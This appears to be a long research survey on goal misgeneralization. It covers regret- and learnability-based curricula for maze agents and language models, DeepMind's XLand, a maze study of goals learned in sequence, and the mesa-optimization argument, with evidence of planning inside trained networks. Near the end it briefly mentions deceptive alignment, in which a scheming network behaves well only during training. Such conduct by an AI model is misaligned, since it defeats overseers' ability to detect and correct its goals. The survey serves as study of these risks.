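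A more restricted version redrew the cheese's position using the original odds, so almost every copy of a distinguishing level had its cheese back in the corner. This version did worse than the one in the main experiments, which left the cheese where it was, so preserving a rare, useful feature helped more than occasionally creating it.

The researchers also replaced regret with a simpler aim, choosing the levels where the agent received the least reward. Agents trained this way did badly even on non-distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the adversary's levels for most values of α, compared with about 18% of levels from the non-distinguishing generator.

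The same problem arises when the adversary chooses partners instead of mazes. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) trained an agent to cooperate with simulated partners. When the adversary only tried to lower the team's score, it kept choosing unhelpful partners, including one that stood still in a corner. Training with an adversary that maximized regret produced a better cooperator.

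### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, unlike in the other two mazes, the proxy is a means to the true goal. Valuing keys becomes wasteful only when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, because at least 7 keys then open nothing.

Even then, collecting too many keys can reduce a mouse's return only slightly. Each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 0.1%, so a mouse that opens all its chests 40 steps late loses only about 4% of its return. It loses much more if it is still gathering keys when the episode ends, because it gets no reward for unopened chests. A mouse that hoards keys efficiently may therefore get only a weak signal to stop.

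Domain randomization again needed about 10% distinguishing levels. To check that agents were failing because of the proxy, the researchers counted the keys each mouse carried. A mouse can use at most three keys in a distinguishing level, so carrying more suggests that it is collecting keys for their own sake. Mice carried more keys in the conditions where the return fell.

Agents trained only on the opposite kind of level, with plentiful keys, did poorly when keys were scarce. Replacing one narrow set of levels with the other only changed where agents failed, so a good training set needs both kinds.

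ACCEL with the oracle solved the maze at every positive share tested, but ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. This is probably because chests are rarer in distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. For example, suppose the best possible return in each of two levels is 2.9. In a level with few chests, the mouse averages 1 and has never scored higher, so its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is 1.9. In a level with many chests, it averages 2.5 and has once reached 2.9, so its estimated regret is 0.4. The adversary therefore picks the second level, where the mouse has less to learn.

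The same bias affected PLR⊥, but it seems to have affected ACCEL more because ACCEL could also make copies of the wrong levels. Editing levels made ACCEL the best method when regret estimates were accurate but a poor one when they were biased, so a more powerful adversary is not necessarily safer.

Returns and key counts show which goal an agent's behaviour fits. These experiments did not test for learned search, reward-seeking or power-seeking. A mouse could end up with seven spare keys because it stockpiles resources or because it habitually heads for the nearest key.

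### Better estimates of regret

Keys and Chests illustrates a wider difficulty with measuring regret. One solution is to train a separate agent to optimal performance in every level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of compute, so with a fixed amount of compute, more accurate estimates mean fewer levels.

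PAIRED needs only one extra agent, the antagonist, to estimate regret, but the adversary can manipulate this estimate. *AI Finds A Way* describes a case in which the adversary could apply forces to the two agents. It appeared to tell them apart, pushing the protagonist noticeably harder and making the task easier for the antagonist. The gap between their returns then overstated how much better the protagonist could have done.

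Buffer methods such as PLR⊥ rely on scores that are easier to compute than regret, but *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual scores measured regret poorly. In a simulated robot navigation task, the researchers compared the scores of 2,500 levels with the agent's success rates. The scores correlated weakly, if at all, with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and the methods spent much of their training on levels the agent had already mastered. Training worked well when the researchers used a score close to true regret and allowed only solvable levels, so the poor results came from the estimates of regret rather than from the theory.

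Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by learnability instead. A level that the agent solves with probability p has a learnability of p(1 − p). This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Training on levels with high learnability produced more robust agents than the existing regret-based methods in four environments.

Learnability can miss the levels that expose a proxy goal. If a corner-seeking mouse never reaches the cheese in some maze, p is zero and so is the learnability, though the regret is close to 1. The stronger the mouse's habit of going to the corner, the less likely learnability is to select such levels. But a mouse that never finds the cheese gets no reward to learn from, so selecting the level for its high regret might not help much either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think learnability may mitigate goal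 misgeneralization to some extent, but said in 2025 that nobody had studied this.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the regret estimates themselves in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They used mazes containing a key and a locked door. In most randomly generated mazes the agent can walk around the door, but in a few it must find the key first. As with distinguishing levels, the adversary has to find this small and important subset. PLR⊥-style training with the two standard estimates did extremely poorly in these mazes.

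Their new estimate uses the agent's predictions of its future return. If the prediction rises partway through an episode and the agent then fails to earn that much, the shortfall counts as regret. Unlike max-latest, the new estimate doesn't require the agent to have already achieved a high return in that level, a requirement that was max-latest's weakness in Keys and Chests. With the new estimate, the same replay method beat the other existing methods. Mead and colleagues did better still with a generator that learns to build the maze piece by piece as the agent explores, though this took about four times as long to train. To avoid selecting impossible levels, they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, so their estimate retains part of the old problem.

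Two other proposals change how levels are scored. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for how badly a model predicts what happens next in the level, and proves that with the right weighting this tightens the bound on the error in estimated regret. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces regret with a measure of how much training on a level changes the agent's network. On unfamiliar mazes, its agents averaged 0.964 over the middle half of results, compared with 0.808 for the strongest rival. Yuan's team and Mead's both measured competence in new mazes without planting a proxy goal, so we don't yet know how well either method would prevent goal misgeneralization.

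More accurate estimates could also lead to the stalled learning that Beukman and colleagues warned about, in which the adversary keeps choosing levels with regret the agent cannot reduce. They demonstrated this with a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. The agent can see the correct lever in some levels but has to guess in others, where the stakes are ten times higher. With exact regret as the score, PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on the guessing levels. The agent then did badly even when it could see the answer, whereas their staged method solved those levels perfectly. Beukman and colleagues note that irreducible regret matters less while estimates are imperfect. Irreducible regret could not arise in the three mouse mazes, where the agent sees everything, but it probably would in many realistic tasks.

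### Regret-based training for language models

For a language model, a prompt or problem takes the place of a level. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) sets up a minimax regret game between a "creator" that writes prompts and a "solver" that answers them. The creator selects prompts with high estimated regret and writes variations on them, much as ACCEL edits mazes.

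*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies learnability to language models, drawing on the method of Rutherford and colleagues. It favours questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. Some developers already discard questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *Actor-Curator* (2026) instead chooses problems by how much they should improve the model. It aims for a high average reward over a fixed distribution of problems, so the minimax regret guarantee doesn't apply.

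*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats regret and learnability as two ways to find tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn quickly, but the two can give opposite results if the aim is to remove a proxy goal. Suppose a model has learned to answer A to every multiple-choice question, like the one Mishra and colleagues trained, and a few questions whose correct answer is C are added. If the model picks A on every attempt, these questions have zero learnability. A learnability filter would then discard the examples that could correct the model, while an exact regret score would rank them first.

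But exact regret would also prioritize questions with a wrong answer key, just as it would a maze with a faulty reward. A learnability filter would also discard such a question if the model always answered it correctly, because every answer would be marked wrong. The survey describes systems that generate both their own tasks and the programs that check the results, so these mistakes could come from the checker as well as from human labels. Ignoring questions that the model always fails protects it from some bad labels, but can also prevent a well-established proxy from being corrected.

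## Agents trained on many goals: DeepMind's XLand and a 2026 maze study

The mazes in the regret experiments varied, but each mouse had one true goal. Two projects suggest what agents learn when the goal varies too. XLand trained agents on hundreds of thousands of games and gave them each game's goal as an input. A 2026 study trained small maze agents on one or two goals in turn, and only the reward indicated what the goal was.

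### How XLand generated its tasks

When DeepMind (2021) announced XLand, it noted that even AlphaZero, its champion program at chess, shogi and Go, had to train separately on each game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) set out to train a single agent that could play games it had never seen.

An XLand task combines a world, a game and up to two other players. The world is a simulated 3D landscape of floors and ramps, containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Even a small landscape of 9 by 9 tiles can take more than 10¹⁶ forms. The game gives each player a goal, built from simple statements that one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another. A goal can require several statements to be true at once or offer alternatives, as in "hold a purple sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent".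 Hide and seek needs only one statement per player. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. With about 200 basic statements, the system can express more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

The agent sees the world from its own viewpoint and receives its goal as a formula at every step. Its reward is 1 on each step when the formula is true and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts 900 steps. The agent never observes the reward or the other players' goals.

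Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so a filter compared the agent with a control policy that moved at random. The filter accepted a task only if the agent rarely scored highly but reliably beat the control policy, and the control policy did poorly. The thresholds changed during training, and better-performing versions of the agent passed theirs on to other versions. Removing the filter lowered the agent's score on its weaker tasks (the 10th percentile) by about 65%.

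Like a learnability filter, these rules discard any task the agent always fails. If an agent misreads some kind of goal, the discarded tasks could include the ones that would correct that mistake.

Training ran through five generations, and the best agent of each served as a teacher for the next. The first two generations used a reward called self reward-play, in which an agent earned reward for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. This got agents to explore, and it meant they gained nothing from a lasting attachment to any one arrangement of objects. Later generations used the ordinary reward.

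### Results on new games

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. It earned some reward in 95% of the 11,746 test tasks that the researchers had kept out of training. The rest were impossible for humans too, for example because they required an opponent to pick something up. Being rewarded on one step out of 900 counts as earning some reward, so a better measure compares the agent with the best mixture of previously trained agents. It scored 112% of that benchmark on the median task and 82% at the 10th percentile.

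The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of Capture the Flag and King of the Hill. The agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 on these but failed some completely. In one, it had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. Every place in its training worlds had a way out, and the researchers suggest that the agent assumed it could not get trapped. As in CoinRun, the agent failed when a feature that had stayed the same throughout training changed, even though almost everything else had varied.

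### Experimenting and recognizing success

In one test the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. It pushed the three together, looked at them, and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, looked again and stopped. Since the agent does not observe its reward, it must have used what it saw to decide when to stop.

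The researchers then looked for signs of this inside the network. They grouped its internal states from 30,000 episodes by similarity and checked whether the groups matched facts about the game. From the groups, they could tell whether the agent was currently in a rewarding state with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The network represented the facts relevant to the alternative the agent was pursuing, but the researchers found no representation of the facts relevant to the others.

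The agent's ability to recognize success was partly built in. As an extra task during training, its network learned to predict which statements in its goal were true. The network was also designed to estimate the return from each alternative in the goal separately, so the agent's ability to switch between alternatives did not come from varied training alone.

The agent's tendency to experiment looks more like something it learned because experimenting helped in many games. When it had no obvious way to reach an object on a higher floor, it threw things about until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and used it as a ramp. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may fall back on experimenting whenever it doesn't know what to do. They also offer a more mundane explanation for the throwing, that the agent has a habit of disturbing the objects around it.

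### A fixed drive or a supplied goal

In the most informative test, the goal changed partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. Across 500 simple tasks, the agent did almost exactly as well on the new goal as an agent whose memory was wiped when the goal changed. An agent that was still pursuing its first goal would have done worse. So Stooke and colleagues had trained an agent that pursued whatever goal they gave it, at least when the goals were simple and the other players stood still.

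This ability does not require a standing desire to succeed. A satnav can find a route to any address and register that the car has arrived without having such a desire. But the results are also compatible with one. An agent that wanted its goal formula to be true, whatever the formula was, would switch goals just as readily, and so would an agent that wanted reward and had learned that the formula indicates how to get it. As with the mice that wanted cheese or reward, their behaviour does not distinguish these agents while the reward is correct, and in XLand no player can interfere with the scoring.

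The agent carried some tendencies from game to game. In one test it could move either of two equally distant spheres, one of which another player wanted. The longer the agent had trained, the more often it left the contested sphere alone, although this did not necessarily earn it more reward on average in that game. Avoiding conflict had presumably earned it more reward in other games. Training on many goals therefore removed attachments to particular objects but left habits that are useful for many goals. That fits a modest version of the amplifier thesis, but these tests gave no evidence that the agent was interested in power or in anything beyond the episode.

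### XLand's successors

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended XLand with "production rules", which let objects turn into other objects. Its agent plays the same task several times and keeps its memory between attempts, so it can use early attempts to find out how the task works. *SIMA 2* (2025), also from DeepMind, is built on the language model Gemini and acts in a wide range of 3D games. In a new environment, it can teach itself skills using tasks and rewards that Gemini generates. Goals no longer have to be written as formulas, but the grader can be wrong. Such errors were very unlikely in XLand, where a simulator checked conditions such as whether a sphere was near a pyramid.

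*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a model that generates interactive worlds in real time, with physics and sound. If agents can train in these worlds, designers will need to build less of the variety by hand.

### What competence across many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve many goals must have learned how its environment works, because its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct those workings.

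The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it goals that consist of up to n steps in order, such as "reach the door, then the machine, then the exit", possibly with alternatives. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. By watching which actions the agent chooses for different goals, one can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

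|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.033 for goals of 501 steps. Longer goals require a more accurate model, even if the agent often fails.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever works with an unknown probability. For each number k, the agent chooses between two goals for 100 pulls: the lever works at most k times, or it works more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of them. If a perfect agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards, the lever must work about 30% of the time. The agent needs information about the lever to choose this well, even if nobody trained it to predict levers.

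One exception is an agent that only has to achieve goals on its next move. Richens and colleagues proved that even if it does this perfectly, its behaviour does not determine the probabilities at all. But in their experiments, they recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed some long goals completely, as long as the agents did well on average.

The original theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random and sees everything relevant, so it does not apply to XLand. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although its proof requires δ to be below one half for agents that act at random. It also shows that competence on a narrower set of goals is enough. But earning a single step of reward in an XLand game falls far short of the competence these theorems require.

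The theorem supports the claim that task diversity builds general ability, but leaves open whether it builds a general motive. In the proof, whoever is testing the agent supplies the goal and infers the agent's predictive model from its behaviour, so the result cannot reveal what the agent would pursue if nobody supplied a goal. The model does not reveal this either, because an accurate model can serve any goal, including a proxy. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem does not show how the agent uses its model, or whether the agent plans with it.

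Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one to conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changes in how its environment works than to pursue new goals in a fixed environment. Adapting to such changes requires knowing what causes what, while knowing what tends to follow its actions is often enough for an agent to pursue new goals.

### Goals learned one after another

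XLand's agents always received their goal as an input. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, examines agents that get no such input and have to learn the goal through training.

Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then made copies and trained each copy on a second goal, which was always red or black. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

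The researchers then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. The 24 test objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes, made 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Nothing in training determined what the agents should do here, so they could have behaved erratically.

Instead, the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object separately for each agent using the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent will choose one over the other. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions matched the agent's preferred object 89.73% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. This figure covers a larger group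 of 298 agents, many of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

An agent with a goal would have a stable ranking like this, but so would a network that simply reacts more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. In the maze experiment by Koch and colleagues, the agent followed colour instead, so which feature an agent follows probably depends on details of the network and the images.

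Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is less surprising given that the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so an agent lost no reward by continuing to favour them.

When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first could also limit what the agent learned about the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent was drawn more strongly to red but only weakly to crosses. It could already find the red cross by heading for red, so it gained little by learning the shape. Adding a new task may therefore do little to change an agent's goals if an old habit already earns most of the reward.

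### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. They assign the agent ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of tracking the network's 4.8 million parameters. These numbers determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and the agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value.

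The method then simulates training by adjusting these few numbers. In each stage, it changes them in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach the training object, until the object's value reaches a fixed target. The agent learns some features faster than others, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another.

A simplified example shows how this reproduces the findings. Suppose all features start at 0 and learn equally fast, and the target is 1.4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.7 each. A red cross is now already worth 0.7, so the next stage has to add only another 0.7, split between the two features:

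| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Diamonds keep their value after the second stage. If red was already valuable, its value increases, and the cross ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had.

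The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance. A version that used only the most recent goal did considerably worse. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order explains only a little of the overall variation, though it can matter a lot when two goals share a feature.

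### Why more features led agents to pursue more objects

Agents trained on more distinct features went on to pursue more objects, which is the finding closest to the amplifier thesis. A single goal has two features, and two goals can have up to four between them. On average, agents still ignored most objects. Longer training may explain some of the increase in pursuit, since the agents trained on three or four features had all trained for two stages.

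Separate attractions to individual features, added together, would produce this trend even without a broader drive to reach objects. Of the 24 test objects, 9 are red or a cross, while 16 are red, blue, a cross or a diamond. An agent drawn only to the features it had trained on would therefore have more objects to pursue after the second goal. In the table, the total value also rises from 1.4 to 2.1 to 2.8 as the number of features goes from two to four, although the calculation includes no general drive to reach objects.

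The study's data mostly support the simpler explanation. Brown and Young compared two ways of describing each agent's choices after the fact. The first gave every object its own value, and the second only added a value for the object's colour to a value for its shape. The second improved on random guessing about 88% as much as the first.

That does not settle the matter, because a general attraction to objects could appear in the additive description as an equal rise in the value of every colour and shape. A cleaner test would use objects that share no colour or shape with the training goals, such as a green circle for an agent trained on red crosses and blue diamonds. Even then, an agent that goes for the green circle may just be treating it as a sort of diamond. In the fitted model, training on diamonds raised the value of circles, which no agent had trained on, while training on crosses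 lowered it. The reported average combines familiar and unfamiliar features, so it cannot distinguish a general attraction to objects from this kind of resemblance.

### Training in sequence and training on a mixture

XLand and the maze study differ in whether an agent with fixed preferences could succeed throughout training, which matters more than the number of goals. This is also the test that separates level diversity from task diversity. In XLand, the goal varied between episodes, and an agent with fixed preferences would have failed many of them. In the maze study, an agent that liked both blue diamonds and red crosses could do well in both stages because it usually met only one of them at a time. The two-stage training was therefore not broad enough to force the agent to give up its preferences, and instead let it accumulate them.

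Brown and Young did not train any agent on two goals at once. Their order-blind model simulates something similar, but it was fitted to agents trained in stages, so its good fit may not mean that a mixture would have much the same effect as a sequence. Mixed training could put both objects in the same maze and reward only one, depending on an instruction. The agent would then need to use the instruction, as XLand's agents did.

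*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) goes further in that direction. The agent pursues the goal it is given, but learns about every possible goal from each step of experience. If it walks past a blue diamond on the way to a red cross, it can learn how to reach either. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent on the same walk would learn only about whichever object currently earned the reward.

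## The 2019 argument that varied tasks favour learned search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that varied training favours networks that work out what to do at run time over networks that rely on ready-made responses. They call this learned search mesa-optimization, and their definition also requires the network to represent internally the objective it uses to compare plans. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

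### Tuning responses or building a search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so ten bits pick one option out of 1,024. Training can tune a network's responses to each kind of situation, or it can build one procedure that searches for a good action in any situation. Tuning is enough for tic-tac-toe, which needs only a few rules, but chess has far too many positions for that, and the best chess programs of 2019 relied on a hand-written search procedure.

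The paper models the choice as

x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x],

where argmax means the value of x that makes the expression largest, and

- N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy;
- P is the total optimization power that training applies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps;
- x is the power that the trained network applies in each situation at run time;
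- f(x) is the share of P that it takes to build a search of strength x;
- x* is the best amount of search.

The remaining power, P − f(x), goes into tuning and is spread across all N situations, while search contributes the full x in each.

The paper leaves f unspecified. Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x², so each extra unit of search takes more effort to build than the last. The best x is then N/2, up to a cap of 10, where building the search uses all the training effort.

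| N | x* | Cost of building search | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Search adds almost nothing with 2 situations, but with 20 it doubles what tuning alone could achieve. This is because a bit of search helps in every situation, while a bit of tuning helps in only one.

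N depends on how many different policies the agent needs, which can be far fewer than the number of levels. CoinRun had 100,000 training levels, but running right and jumping over obstacles worked in nearly all of them, so N was arguably small. Chess has a single goal but an enormous N. Varied levels can therefore favour search even when the task stays the same, if the levels need different solutions. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is somewhat vague, since one can divide an environment into situations more or less finely.

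### Compression and narrow tasks

A second argument in the paper is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can compress a long list of responses. For one long, complicated maze, a list of every turn is longer than a general method for solving mazes. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a network that solves any maze after practising on only one.

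Since variety seems to favour search, Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks, for example by building many narrow AI services instead of one general system. The single-maze example implies that this might not be enough to prevent search. Narrowing the levels along with the goals could also make proxy goals worse, because it might remove the levels that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal. Developers could instead give each system one goal and varied levels, but chess suggests that this can favour search too. A narrow system would still have fewer things to plan about.

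*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the compression argument is much weaker when a network has a fixed amount of computation and training only modestly favours short descriptions. Searching for a route through a maze each time takes more computation than following a stored list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they expect a penalty on running time to favour ready-made heuristics. One reply is that a compact procedure leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one.

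Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested a similar trade-off in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network had to predict the next ball from those already drawn. It could memorize the training urns and infer which one the balls came from, or use a general method, estimating the mix from the colours drawn so far. Networks memorized the urns when trained on few of them and used the general method when trained on many. With intermediate numbers, they began with the general method and later switched to memorizing.

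The proposed explanation is a tradeoff between fit and complexity. Memorizing predicts the training data better, and this advantage counts for more as training continues. But memorizing is also more complex, and its complexity grows with the number of urns. A model of this tradeoff with three fitted parameters predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. Larger networks memorized more, which suggests that the pressure toward simpler solutions weakens with size.

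Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that a small transformer switches from memorizing to generalizing because of how fast its competing parts learn, not because it lacks capacity. The kind of variety matters too. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the number of training tasks from the range they cover, measured as an angle. Networks trained on a narrow range did poorly on tasks far outside it, and the switch to good performance came at a range of about 120°, regardless of their depth.

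These results support the claim that variety favours general procedures over stored answers. They don't show that the general procedure will be a search, because counting coloured balls is not search.

### Shortcuts, run-time limits and reachability

The formula assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy. In practice, situations often share heuristics that work well enough. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained transformers on diagrams of points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path between them. One network trained on 883 million randomly generated examples, most of which required looking only one or two steps ahead. It did badly on longer paths, including lengths it had seen in training. Another trained on examples designed to make shortcuts useless, with short and long paths equally common.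 It was almost perfect, and the researchers found that its layers worked out, for all points at once, which other points could be reached from each.

Removing the shortcuts therefore produced robust search where hundreds of millions of varied examples had not. Levels where a proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour similarly stop the proxy from working, so a training set designed to expose proxies might also encourage search.

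The formula also assumes that the effort needed to build a search does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. But search became harder for the transformers to learn as the diagrams grew, and making the networks larger did not solve the problem.

Run-time computation is limited as well. If a network could do only 3 bits of search, x* in the example would stop at 3 however large N became. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a more serious effect in networks trained to decide which points in a diagram were connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this correctly if no connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers. The exact method cannot handle longer paths, so when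 these are common in training, the network is pushed towards a shortcut, which is to guess that two points are connected if both have many links.

A standard two-layer transformer trained on unrestricted random diagrams was nearly perfect on new diagrams of the same kind but failed almost completely on two separate chains. It handled the chains after the researchers removed diagrams beyond the 9-step limit from training. Some variety was still necessary, because simplified networks trained only on paths shorter than their limit failed on longer ones. Extra variety can thus make a network rely less on a general algorithm if it includes too many problems beyond the network's limit.

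Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a search procedure that would work well once complete, because it improves a network through many small changes and a partly built search procedure may be useless. In the worked example, suppose any search needs an extra 60 units to set up. Search is then worthwhile only when N is at least 16. Even above that number, gradient descent might never produce a search procedure, because it doesn't compare finished networks and choose the best.

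### Planning inside trained networks

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found planning inside several trained networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. Leela normally combines this network with a hand-written search, and the network is trained to match that search's choices, so varied positions may not be the only reason it learned to look ahead.

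The formula adds tuning and search together, but in Leela they can conflict. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers found the winning move but its final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers favoured safer moves over the sacrifices that most of these puzzles required. When the researchers counteracted that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding a search inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the search controls what the network does.

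The Sokoban agent provides clearer evidence, since nobody trained it to imitate a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on levels with a short route and a long one. Altering the agent's internal plan made it take the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer was altered, compared with about 30% for random alterations. The agent began to benefit from extra computation at about the same point in training as these plans appeared.

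In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the method in a similar network. Parts of its memory act as maps of the board, each marking the squares from which a box or the agent should move in a certain direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the strength of its path-extending connections by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

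This network runs its layers three times before each move and carries its memory forward. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that such memory would make search easier to learn, so the design may have contributed as much as the variety of levels.

The evidence from language models is more modest. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When asked to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records, the largest model represented "accountant" before writing "an". Suppressing that representation made "an" less likely. This kind of planning increased with model size, but even the larger models rarely planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

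### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained the same agent on more and less varied levels and compared the internal planning that resulted. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined had trained on 900,000 levels, but we don't know whether 900 would have been enough for it to learn to plan. One could train copies on different numbers of levels and use existing methods to look for plans in each. The comparison should include copies that perform equally well in training, since a weak player might lack plans simply because it has learned little.

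The closest reinforcement learning experiment measures only behaviour. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a game in which an agent combines objects to make a target object. They varied the map, the objects and the recipe structure separately. An agent can reuse the same order of steps on a new map or with new objects, but a new recipe structure needs a new order, so variety in recipe structure is the closest to Hubinger and colleagues' N.

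Increasing any of the three kinds of variety reduced the drop in performance when agents moved to new tasks. Only variety in recipe structure also improved their performance on the old tasks after further training. Over a longer sequence of changes, however, agents with very varied training got stuck at a lower success rate on new tasks. Learned search could help explain the better transfer, but so could reusable heuristics, and success rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

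### What the search looks for

The formula gives the amount of search that training should favour, but it contains no term for the goal. Like the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues, it concerns a capacity that could serve any goal.

Hubinger and colleagues treat the network's goal as a separate problem because training selects a network for its outputs, and different goals can produce the same outputs, as with the mice that wanted cheese or reward. The paper also describes deceptive alignment, which is how a schemer behaves in training.

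"Risks from Learned Optimization" also gives a reason why complex environments might favour proxies. If evolution had made people care only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly avoids that calculation. Similarly, a network whose search aims at a good proxy can use its limited computation for planning instead of working out what leads to reward. Limiting run-time computation might therefore make search less likely to arise, but make proxy goals more likely if it does.

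This saving requires a stable link between the proxy and reward. Training on widely varied tasks would break that link for coins or corners, but perhaps not for things that are useful in most tasks. The 2019 model cannot predict which goal would replace them. Finding a plan inside a network does not identify the network's goal either. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) leaves identifying its planning network's goal to further research.

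## Which motives can remain once simple proxies are ruled out

Suppose varied training works as the cure thesis predicts. The reward is correct, and the agent does what the true goal requires in every training level, wherever the coin or the cheese is. The network must then contain a lot of information about the true goal. Hubinger and colleagues think that enough training in diverse enough environments would plausibly lead a network to fully represent that goal, but that the agent might still not care about it.

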